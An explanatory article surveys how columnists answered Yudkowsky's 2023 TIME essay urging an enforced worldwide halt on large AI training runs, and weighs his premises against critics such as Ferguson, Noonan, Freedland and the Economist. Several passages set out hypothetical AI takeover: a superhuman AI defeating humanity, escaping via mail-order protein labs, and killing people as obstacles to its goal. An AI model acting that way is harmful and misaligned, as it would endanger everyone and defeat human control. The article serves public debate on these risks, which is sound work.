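# How opinion writers responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay on shutting down AI development

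## What did the TIME essay argue, and how did it become news?

On 29 March 2023, the American news magazine TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky called on governments to halt the training of large artificial intelligence (AI) systems worldwide and indefinitely. He wrote that everyone would die without a halt, and that governments should be ready to bomb a datacenter that defied the ban. Columnists responded to the essay within days. Some shared his alarm, while others laughed at him or accused him of inciting violence. Commentators were still quoting the essay in 2026.

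Yudkowsky, born in 1979, left school in the eighth grade and taught himself. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He also wrote a widely read Harry Potter fan-fiction novel. In its contributor note, TIME introduced him as a decision theorist, someone who formally studies how an agent should make choices, and as a founder of the field of alignment. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want.

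### The moment

The San Francisco company OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, two weeks before the essay appeared. Companies make such a model in a training run, in which a cluster of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) spends weeks or months adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model predicts text well. No engineer writes those numbers by hand, and in 2023 nobody could work out from them what the model would do. The size of a training run matters to everything Yudkowsky proposed, because a cluster that large is expensive and hard to hide, so a government could in principle find it and close it.

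An open letter had already put AI in the news on the day the essay came out. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, is dated 22 March but became public a week later. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors checking compliance. The dangers the signatories listed included machine-made propaganda, job losses and the "loss of control of our civilization". They included Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not asking for a ban on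 all AI research or on products already for sale.

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter, although Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, did. Yudkowsky wrote that he respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that they were "asking for too little to solve it".

### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky did not number his steps, but they separate cleanly into six. They concern superhuman AI, or superintelligence: AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Opponents call people who expect such AI to cause human extinction "doomers", usually with hostility.)

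1. Superhuman AI may arrive without a clear warning. The signatories of the pause letter worried about "human-competitive" systems. Yudkowsky put the danger further on, where AI becomes smarter than people. Nobody can calculate in advance where the thresholds lie, and he could imagine a lab crossing them "without noticing".

2. Nobody knows how to make such an AI care about people. He allowed that engineers could in principle build that care in. But they were "not ready", and they were working with systems made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". OpenAI's plan was to have a future AI do the alignment work; DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all, he wrote.

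3. A superhuman AI that does not care about people would defeat them, and it could act outside the internet. It would not have to hate anyone, since people are "made of atoms it can use for something else". He compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing Stockfish 15, a chess program far stronger than any human, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. As for getting out of the computer, laboratories already produce proteins from DNA sequences that customers send by email. An AI with only an internet connection could use them to build artificial life forms, or go straight to manufacturing at the scale of molecules.

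4. There is no second try. Engineers normally learn from what breaks. After this failure nobody would be left to learn anything.

5. Solving the problem could take decades. It took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought safety could well take at least half that time, where safety means only "not killing literally everyone". That is 30 years or more, and a six-month pause covers at most one sixtieth of it.

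6. Only an enforced worldwide halt is left. Many researchers privately expect a catastrophe, he wrote, but each believes that the others will carry on if one person quits, and so they all stay. He wanted the rest of humanity to step in and break the deadlock from outside.

Premises 1 to 4 describe the danger, premise 5 rules out a short pause, and premise 6 draws a policy from the others. A reader could therefore accept that superhuman AI would probably be fatal and still think the remedy unworkable. Another could think the remedy logical for anyone who believes in the danger, but not believe in it themselves. Someone who rejects premise 2, that nobody knows how to make AI care about people, has little reason to consider the rest.

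Yudkowsky also stated his conclusion with very little doubt. He called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen" if people built superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". Writers quoting him can easily leave out that condition. He expected AI to kill everyone if companies built it soon and in the way they were then building it, but he did not think this was inevitable.

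The essay also has two passages outside this chain of argument. In one, Yudkowsky raised the moral question of whether AI systems might become conscious and deserve rights, which he marked as an aside because the danger doesn't depend on it. The other describes an email from his partner, who wrote that she had read about GPT-4's results in standardized tests on the same day her daughter Nina lost a tooth, and that it was "all going too fast". Yudkowsky used the email to explain that he was done with "political chess about a six-month moratorium" because people he knew were grieving for children they did not expect to grow up. Such a personal passage is unusual in an essay on technology policy, and it helps explain why so many readers responded to the essay's tone.

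### The proposal, and the two disputed sentences

Yudkowsky's policy would begin with an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. If the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Governments would then shut down all the large GPU clusters. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and keep lowering the cap as programmers found ways to get the same ability from less computation. Militaries would get no exemption. Yudkowsky considered a single exception, for AI that is trained only to solve problems in biology, never reads text from the internet and stops short of talking or planning, but he would have dropped it if it complicated the negotiations.

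Yudkowsky proposed international agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and he wanted governments to track every GPU sold. If intelligence agencies learned that a country outside the agreements was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than "a shooting conflict between nations" and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

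In the next paragraph, which contains the other much-disputed sentence, Yudkowsky wrote that diplomats should make explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He added that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. The loudest quarrel over the essay was about whether the two disputed sentences amount to a call for violence. As written, they describe what states should be prepared to do to a state outside an agreement that did not yet exist.

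Copies of the essay differ slightly. On the day it was published, the forum user jacquesthibs posted long excerpts under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. One line in the excerpts reads "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries", while TIME's text reads "No exceptions for governments and militaries". TIME may have shortened the line after publication. The meaning is the same, and the two disputed sentences are identical in both versions.

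A more important difference is that the authorised repost of the TIME essay ends with notes that Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, about the use of force and about nuclear weapons. TIME's own page lacks them, so a columnist who read only the magazine would have missed his explanations. In the later note he also admitted that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He had spelled it out because he thought people who asked what survival would take deserved an honest answer.

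### Gaps in the argument

Yudkowsky's case for the danger is thin, given how much he demands. He asserts premises 2 and 3 more than he argues for them. To support the claim that nobody can make an AI care about people, he offers the remark about inscrutable numbers and his scorn for OpenAI's plan, which he thought "ought to be enough to get any sensible person to panic". He does not explain why the plan would fail. To support the claim that a superhuman AI would win, he offers comparisons and one sketch of a route through a protein laboratory. He says that "many researchers" share his expectation but names none and cites no survey.

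Readers of the essay can fairly ask why an AI would want anybody's atoms, because it omits two well-known arguments that would have answered much of that question. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not want anything that people would call good. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a system will usually do better at whatever it is trying to achieve if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so even systems with harmless-looking goals can end up in conflict with people.

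A user named lilly reported in the thread that jacquesthibs had opened that she had sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts. Another found the piece overwrought and was reminded of the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone. A third found it hard to argue with because they knew so little about the subject, and the fourth thought the tone was over the top. Two of the four complained of missing steps in the reasoning, yet all of them came away wanting AI development to slow down or to have more safeguards. Four friends of one forum user do not represent TIME's readership, but their answers suggest that the essay could lead people to favor caution without convincing them of its premises.

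The proposal is also incomplete. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the cap on computing power, named no body to run the agreement, and didn't say what evidence of safety would be enough to end the halt. Some of these omissions are due to the format, since a magazine essay has no room for a draft treaty, and he had been writing about AI risk at length for years. But most of the people who would soon comment on him had only the essay to work from.

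### The White House briefing

The essay became political news within a day. On Thursday 30 March, Fox News' White House correspondent, Peter Doocy, brought it up at the daily press briefing. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), includes the exchange, and Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies Doocy as the questioner and Yudkowsky's essay as his source.

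Doocy began with the pause letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022 on issues such as data privacy and discrimination by algorithms. He then told her that an expert from MIRI was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

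People in the room laughed at this point, according to the transcript, and Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She answered that there was "a comprehensive process in place", a phrase she used in some form five times during the exchange. Doocy then asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, a question Yudkowsky had set aside as irrelevant to the danger. Nobody mentioned treaties or airstrikes. Jean-Pierre thanked Doocy for the drama, and the next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

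It is hard to tell from this what people were laughing at. Doocy's deadpan understatement was itself a joke, and Jean-Pierre first responded to his performance. She also said that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", but she never said whether she thought the prediction was crazy. Fox News asked the National Security Council for comment and had received none more than 24 hours later.

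President Biden was not answering questions at the briefing and came up only in Doocy's follow-up, though some later accounts say a reporter put the question to him. They may be confusing the briefing with an exchange the following week. On 4 April, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), a reporter asked Biden whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be." The question did not refer to Yudkowsky. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* makes a smaller error, placing the briefing on Friday.

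The clip spread to Britain, where the Independent put the laughter in the headline of its news report, Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (2023). Business Insider covered the essay itself as news, alongside a letter calling for a pause, which had 1,125 signatures at the time. On the Effective Altruism Forum, jacquesthibs worried on the first night that the essay would alienate people and make the cause lose credibility, and wrote a day later that things had "blown up way more than I expected".

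Opinion writers soon wrote about the laughter itself. In *Open the AI Doors*, an excerpt published by RealClearBooks, a writer who covers AI recalled the press corps' amusement and "saw nothing to chuckle at". The writer did not side with Yudkowsky, however, and feared that such dire warnings might stop a technology with immense promise.

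## Which columnists took the essay seriously?

The writer who did not find the White House exchange funny took Yudkowsky's prediction seriously but thought he was wrong about what to do. Several columnists reached much the same view in the spring of 2023. They accepted that very capable AI might be dangerous but argued that no government could bring about the halt he wanted. They were objecting to premise 6, the enforced worldwide halt. Other writers doubted premises 1 to 4, which concern the danger itself.

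### Niall Ferguson and the Baruch Plan

Niall Ferguson's *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (2023) begins with a long quotation of Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth will die, followed by the question "Do I have your attention now?" Ferguson is a historian at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Bloomberg Opinion published the column on 9 April, eleven days after the essay. Under the headline, according to the blog post *Will AI Be The Death Of Me?* (2023), Bloomberg told readers that the "Cassandras" had "a very good point". (Cassandra, in Greek myth, foretold disasters correctly and nobody believed her.)

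Ferguson wrote that Yudkowsky was "not some random Cassandra". He mentioned MIRI and Yudkowsky's long record of writing about AI. From the research for his own book *Doom*, a history of catastrophes, he recalled Yudkowsky's warning that someone might unwittingly create an AI that turns against humanity. Ferguson gave the example of an AI that is told to halt climate change and decides to annihilate people. He also cited Yudkowsky's joke version of Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. In the joke, the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. These are reasons to listen to Yudkowsky, but they don't show that he is right. Ferguson repeated the claims that a superhuman AI would not care about people and would defeat them, without testing either claim.

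Ferguson also made Yudkowsky sound closer to the pause letter than he was. He wrote that Yudkowsky and the letter's signatories both feared the development of superhuman AI without an international regulatory framework, and that the "only real difference" was that Yudkowsky doubted anyone could devise one in six months. But Yudkowsky's complaint was that the science of alignment was missing and could take decades to develop (premises 2 and 5). He thought that even if diplomats agreed on rules in a week, everyone would still die if those rules let the training runs continue. Ferguson had turned a scientific problem into a diplomatic one, about which he had evidence as a historian.

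His main example was the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a state that cheated. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

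Ferguson gave Yudkowsky's freeze "about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan". He thought later arms-control efforts had done only somewhat better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and the superpowers eventually shrank their arsenals. But the Soviets never stopped their research on biological weapons, even after the convention against them came into force in 1975.

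Unlike the Baruch Plan, which needed Soviet consent, Yudkowsky's halt does not need every country to agree. He wanted an alliance of nuclear-armed states to enforce the ban on countries outside it, and in his note of 31 March on the TIME essay he agreed that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable. Ferguson leaves this part out. Although he is writing about nuclear diplomacy, he never mentions the airstrike or the nuclear exchange, so his readers see a milder proposal and do not learn how Yudkowsky would deal with a country that refuses to join. The comparison still applies to the alliance's members. In Yudkowsky's own example, the United States, Britain and China are inside the alliance and Russia is outside, and Washington and Beijing would have to trust each other a good deal more than Truman and Stalin did.

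The history after 1946 is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Arms control partly worked, and that was enough to avoid a nuclear war. If there is no second try with superhuman AI (premise 4), partial success is not enough, because a single undetected project could kill everyone. A treaty as effective as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which several countries never joined or later left, would then be a failure.

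Ferguson also expected failure because so much private money goes into AI. Governments ran the nuclear programmes, but companies do most AI research. He cited figures from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI showing that private investors put $92 billion into AI worldwide in 2022, more than half of it in the United States, and that companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models while universities produced three. "Good luck turning all that off," he wrote. The $92 billion overstates how much would have to be turned off, because it covers AI of every kind, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to stop large training runs and close large GPU clusters. The US government also has more control over the American share than it ever had over Soviet weapons laboratories. The investment is better evidence that companies would lobby hard against a halt than that a government could not impose one.

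### Where Ferguson's column ends

Ferguson then discussed people who thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating. Matt Parlmer, founder of the machine-tool firm GenFab, had written on Twitter that Yudkowsky and other "hardline anti-AI cultists" did not understand the basic technology and were not in control of their emotions. "Many things are coming, Skynet is not one of them," he wrote, referring to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He also argued that a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the Atlantic, had told his staff about using GPT-4 and an image generator to make a children's book for his nine-year-old's birthday. Ferguson also quoted his Bloomberg colleague Tyler Cowen, an economist who doubted that a six-month delay would teach anyone much, and discussed Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, who had written a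 book in praise of AI with GPT-4 as co-author.

Ferguson was unimpressed by these defenses of AI. He observed that the defenders "all seem to be quite heavily invested in AI" and that most of them admitted that intelligence superior to ours carried some risk. In his summary, Hoffman was asking for trust and threatening that worse people would build the technology if anyone held the good ones back. Ferguson presented himself as disinterested, saying that he had no AI investments and that no AI could write a better biography of Henry Kissinger than he could, partly because many of the documents were not machine-readable.

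Ferguson's point about investments is a fair warning to readers, but he doesn't say what stake Parlmer or Thompson had, and a financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Thompson's story is weak because GPT-4's usefulness for a birthday present has no bearing on what a far more capable system would do. The admission of some risk matters more, because someone who grants even a small chance of extinction needs to explain why it is worth taking. Ferguson found no such explanation in Hoffman's appeal to trust.

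The syndicated copy in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, breaks off at this point with "To be continued". Someone who read only that instalment would take Ferguson for a near ally of Yudkowsky. The American trade magazine Financial Advisor has the whole column, *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, and the rest of it takes the argument in a different direction.

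In the second half Ferguson narrowed the subject to language models. He thought they seemed harmless on the surface, because they only add one plausible word after another, but after reading a long technical report on GPT-4's abilities he concluded that it was "much smarter than me". He proposed calling it inhuman intelligence, which its makers had trained to sound like us. It reminded him of Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations that cannot trust each other must destroy each other. It also reminded him of John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids*, in which people farm dangerous plants for their oil until most of humanity goes blind and the plants gain the advantage.

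Ferguson suggested that a future GPT might turn on people because its training data would be full of respectable sources saying that humans threaten the planet. This is a weaker argument than Yudkowsky's, because a developer could address it by changing the training data. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could kill people without any grievance or opinion about the climate, because it had a use for their atoms.

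Ferguson then set aside the idea of an AI that makes its own decisions. He quoted a Hoover colleague, Manny Rincon-Cruz, who argued that language models manipulate people, not atoms or bits. On this view, the risk is that people use the models to tear each other apart. Ferguson cited a Belgian father of two who had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change, and he expected a flood of faked content in the 2024 American election. He told anyone who still could not see the problem to email Yudkowsky, but to make sure that "it's really him who replies".

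Ferguson's column opens with extinction but ends with deepfakes. Propaganda was one of the dangers in the pause letter, but it is not part of Yudkowsky's argument. Premise 3 is that a superhuman AI could act outside the internet. Rincon-Cruz's remark would contradict this if it applied to such an AI, but it describes the chatbots of 2023, which Yudkowsky had not said would kill anyone. In a later column for the Free Press, Ferguson again treated disaster as a real possibility. He asked whether it would be an ordinary financial crisis or something "more like science fiction", with an AI model running amok. The worst case he described there was a third world war.

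### Peggy Noonan's pause of years

Peggy Noonan's Wall Street Journal column *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, published the same week as the essay, went further than the pause letter. She wrote that six months "won't be enough". She wanted a pause of a few years and a world congress to discuss the matter. She did not name Yudkowsky, and nothing in the column suggests that she had read him.

She had other reasons for alarm. She described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the New York Times writer Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and that he should leave his wife. She quoted Kissinger, who had asked in the Journal what would happen if nobody could completely control the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, had just told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" AI could wipe out humanity. But most of the column is about the companies. She wrote that Facebook had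 known Instagram harmed some teenage girls and had changed almost nothing, and that Google faced accusations of monopoly and of spying on staff who tried to organise. Over 40 years she had come to see the industry's leaders, who were now setting the moral limits for AI, as "morally and ethically shallow", and some of them as sociopaths.

Noonan concluded that "AI will be as benign or malignant as its creators." Yudkowsky believed nearly the opposite. In his view, if nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people (premise 2), it will kill everyone whether its builders are good or bad. Noonan did notice that the makers of AI do not fully understand how it works, which is close to his remark about inscrutable numbers, but she used this to show that they were reckless. Putting better people in charge of the laboratories would weaken her argument but not his. Her argument also rests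 on things that readers could check in 2023, such as Facebook's conduct, and requires no view about superintelligence.

### An optimist at City Journal

City Journal's *Should We Pause AI?* is the full text of the piece RealClearBooks excerpted in April as *Open the AI Doors*. City Journal belongs to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The writer, who mentions having a technical background, worried most about large industrial accidents caused by misuse of AI.

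The writer, a declared optimist, concedes that some AI model seemed close to outdoing the best mathematicians and scientists at making discoveries, which would be outside all historical experience. The writer also concedes that nobody could know before switching it on whether it would value human flourishing or quickly conclude that "our continued existence is more trouble than it's worth," because researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it. OpenAI was already asking the public for new tests, since GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile on many exams meant for people.

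The writer objected to the remedy, arguing that stopping work tomorrow would not prevent serious disruption. Programmers were nowhere near exhausting what existing models could do, and anyone could download some of those models and run them on a laptop. The writer also saw no way to pause development, since no world body could win every government's agreement and international cooperation was getting worse. For the writer, the remaining question was who would get there first, "us, or our rivals", and America would be less safe if it slowed down and lost the race.

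The point about laptops doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's plan, which would stop new, larger systems and leave old ones alone. The point about the race is more serious, but he had anticipated it. He called AI a technology that "can have no true owner" and anyone who talked of arms races a fool. If a superhuman AI would kill everyone, including its makers, building it first brings no advantage. To answer him, the writer would need a reason to think that an American superintelligence would spare people, and the writer has already said that nobody knows.

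### The major newspapers

A search for columns from the spring of 2023 that answered the essay by name found one, in the Guardian. The search also covered the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Financial Times, the Telegraph and the Economist. It may have missed other responses, because paywalls hide much of what newspapers print, search engines index columns unevenly, and a writer can answer an argument without naming its author.

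Jonathan Freedland wrote his Guardian column in May, when the warnings had gained more famous backers. Hinton had resigned from Google and said he regretted his part in creating AI. A few days after the column, the heads of the three leading AI labs signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #14* that nobody laughed when a reporter raised extinction at the White House again.

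Freedland, in *The chilling battle with AI*, called Yudkowsky "perhaps the severest of the Cassandras" and a leader in the field for two decades. He quoted the prediction that every human would die and retold the scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory. He admitted that this sounded "a bit Hollywood" until one learned that such laboratories exist. He also gave a reason for the killing that Yudkowsky had left out of the essay. Freedland's AI has a goal, and it kills people because they have become an obstacle to that goal, or merely an inconvenience. This plain-language version of instrumental convergence makes the column easier to follow than the essay on why an AI would harm anyone. Freedland assumed, rather than showed, that an AI could "surely" get from a mail-order protein to artificial life without too much trouble.

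Freedland was hopeful about politics, unlike Ferguson, though he used some of the same history. He wrote that ethics laws had stopped scientists from cloning people and that governments controlled chemical weapons, "however imperfectly". He also cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had written that countries reshaped the international order after 1945 to keep nuclear weapons in check. Freedland suggested limiting computing power and training data, keeping knowledge of biotechnology and nuclear weapons away from AI systems, and making bots identify themselves. In the longer version of the column at Ben's Bites, he joked that a six-month moratorium might pass before anyone had organised a meeting. He did not mention airstrikes or closing GPU clusters. His precedents support his modest proposals better than they support Yudkowsky's halt, because no large industry depended on cloning people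 and even imperfect control of chemical weapons is worth having.

In his New York Times column *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, Ross Douthat replied to the pause letter and to "A.I. alarmists" in general, without naming Yudkowsky. He pointed out that the treaties restricting nuclear tests came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He argued that people restrain a technology when they can picture what it does, and that nobody could have persuaded them to regulate TikTok in 1993. The alarmists had only uncertain scenarios, he said, though he granted that this "doesn't make their arguments wrong".

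Douthat then tested one supposed power of a superintelligence, the ability to predict political events. Early in Syria's civil war, he noted, the average pundit might have given President Assad a 40 percent chance of falling within six months, while the best forecasters said less than 25 percent. That is better, but not enough for a statesman to rely on. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring diminishing returns because the world is too complex to foresee in detail. His argument bears on premise 3, that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity, and few columnists examined how that would happen. But it applies to only some of the ways an AI could do this, since designing a pathogen, for example, doesn't require predicting when a dictator will fall.

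The Economist's *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023) combines an unsigned editorial with a science report, and neither names Yudkowsky. It includes survey evidence that his essay lacks. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, 48 percent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. A quarter put it at zero, and the median estimate was 5 percent. In another study, the median AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 0.38 percent. Many researchers therefore took extinction seriously in 2023, but the typical one was far from considering it the obvious outcome.

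The Economist did not dismiss the disaster scenarios but said they involved "a huge amount of guesswork". Many of the scenarios assumed that a rogue AI would have all the energy, money and computing power it wanted, although people might deny it these resources. The paper thought a pause would be an over-reaction and unenforceable. It would consider treaties like those on nuclear weapons "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk".

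Waiting for evidence is sensible with most technologies, and Douthat's remark about Hiroshima suggests that politics works this way too. Yudkowsky argues that waiting will not work with AI because there will be no clear warning (premise 1) and no second try (premise 4). But he does not consider whether a weaker AI might do enough damage to frighten governments before a stronger one exists, and the Economist's policy depends on something like that happening.

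### Impossible or unnecessary?

Some writers emphasised their doubts about the danger. Ronald Bailey, writing in the American libertarian magazine Reason (2023), quoted the essay by name and compared it with earlier prophecies of doom that had failed. He thought the pause letter demanded "nearly perfect foresight", since its signatories wanted confidence in a system's effects before anyone developed it. Failed prophecies are a reason to start out sceptical, but they don't prove that a new one is wrong. Malik's Observer column, *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (2023), began with Randal Quran Reid, who spent six days in a Georgia jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. In its headline, the Observer called fears about AI "fantasy" and said they obscured how people already abuse the technology. Reid's arrest is a real harm whether or not Yudkowsky was right.

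The writers who discussed both the danger and a halt or pause divide as follows.

| Writer | Names Yudkowsky | On the danger | On a halt or pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | Yes | Real, but mainly manipulation and civil strife | A full freeze will fail |
| Noonan | No | Real, because of who builds AI | Wants a pause of a few years |
| City Journal | Yes | Possible | Impossible, and harmful if America alone slows down |
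| Freedland | Yes | Real | Difficult, with hopeful precedents |
| Douthat | No | Doubtful | Hard to win support for before a disaster |
| The Economist | No | Possible but speculative | Excessive and unenforceable |
| Reason | Yes | Doubtful | Demands impossible foresight |

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan either, and he wrote in the same note of 31 March that he had spent 20 years trying to create other options. A critic who shows that governments will not agree to a halt has therefore not refuted him. If premises 1 to 4 are true, the critic has only confirmed how bad the situation is.

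Whether a shutdown is feasible also depends on whether policymakers share Yudkowsky's fear. He wrote in the essay that so large a demand could succeed only if they realised that their own children would die otherwise. Shared fear may not be enough, since Baruch's proposal failed among governments that feared the bomb but feared each other more. But Ferguson and the City Journal writer were predicting what governments would do when hardly anyone in power shared Yudkowsky's fear, and he too expected a shutdown to fail under those conditions.

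## What did the ridicule say, and does it bear on whether the essay was right?

Ferguson and the City Journal writer doubted that a shutdown could work, but neither ridiculed the prediction of human extinction. Other writers did. They compared Yudkowsky to a failed prophet and a cultist, accused him of selling fear for a living, and said that bee stings were more dangerous than AI. Their insults include claims that can be checked, and a few of those claims weaken the essay.

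### The failed prophet

Archie McKenzie's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) appeared two days after Yudkowsky's essay, in the newsletter of Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old fears about new technology. McKenzie, a computer science student at Princeton according to Big Think's author page *Archie McKenzie*, opens with a quotation that sounds like Yudkowsky's warning: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." The quotation is from Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine. The world's population grew from three and a half billion then to more than eight billion by 2023. McKenzie wrote that the famines never happened because farming efficiency grew faster than the population.

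McKenzie called Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fearmongers who had too much invested in their views to question them. The adaptation in Big Think (2023) is milder. It calls Ehrlich "gloomy" instead of "clueless" and omits the phrase "doomsday cultist", and McKenzie hopes in it that Yudkowsky will learn from his blunder.

Ehrlich was wrong about food, but that has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superhuman AI. The comparison is relevant only if he is an example of a pattern in which alarms about the future usually prove false. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, argued from this pattern in *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*. He recommended Pessimists Archive for its examples, such as the fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 recalled that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in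 2023, compared the fear of AI to old fears about coffee.

Scott Alexander answered the coffee comparison on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He pointed out that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin until each had harmed many people. To argue from false alarms, someone would have to show that they are more common than ignored warnings, and he doubted that anyone had. A website that collects foolish fears cannot settle this, because it leaves out the warnings that came true. Alexander added that even the coffee fears were partly right. Kings and queens thought coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them helped bring about the French Revolution. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on why people so often expect technology to destroy civilisation, concedes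 that each prediction has its own reasoning, "which should be evaluated apart from the broader trend".

Yudkowsky's own forecasts are more relevant than Ehrlich's. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected some of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). At about the age of 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, "no later than 2010", and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he believed that his own small team would create an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that could improve its own code and didn't need much computing power. He thought it at least plausible that the world's economic output would then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than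 a week.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad forecasts and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He concluded only that people should not take Yudkowsky's word for how likely extinction is, and he still thought the risk deserved "extremely serious attention". A TIME reader who could not judge whether a superhuman AI would kill everyone had little to go on except Yudkowsky's confidence. His record is a good reason to discount that confidence, but not to discount an argument the reader can follow unaided. The old forecasts also show how much his picture of AI had changed by 2023. In 2008 he imagined an AI that could be built in a basement, and his later plan to find and close large GPU clusters would have done little to stop it.

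McKenzie's best technical objection was to Yudkowsky's comparison with a chess program. He argued that chess has fixed limits and a program can improve by playing itself millions of times, but an AI can't practice that way in the real world. He also doubted, much as Douthat did, that extra intelligence keeps bringing the same benefit. Both objections are to premise 3, that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity, and their strength doesn't depend on Ehrlich's failed famine predictions.

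McKenzie also described what happened when governments believed Ehrlich. India sterilised people by force and China imposed the one-child policy, with support from institutions such as the World Bank. This history is a serious warning about acting on a false alarm, although it cannot show that an alarm is false. McKenzie weakened the warning by calling Yudkowsky a fatalist who thinks there is "nothing you can do but wait for death", and then attacking him for wanting governments to track every GPU and bomb datacenters. The two criticisms conflict, because proposing policies suggests that Yudkowsky thought something could be done.

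### An apocalyptic religion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book about the press's turn against technology companies, made a broader attack in a mid-April 2023 Techdirt column, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She quoted Yann LeCun as saying that "AI doomism is quickly becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", with prophecies about an all-powerful entity "that doesn't actually exist". LeCun's opinion carried weight because he is a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. TIME's profile *Yann LeCun* reports that he also called the fears "preposterous" and likened them to an "apocalyptic cult".

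Yudkowsky would agree that the entity does not exist, since he was asking governments to prevent anyone from building it. A belief can also resemble a religious one and still be true. Astronomers aren't called a cult for expecting the Earth to end in fire when the Sun swells, because they reached that conclusion by observing stars.

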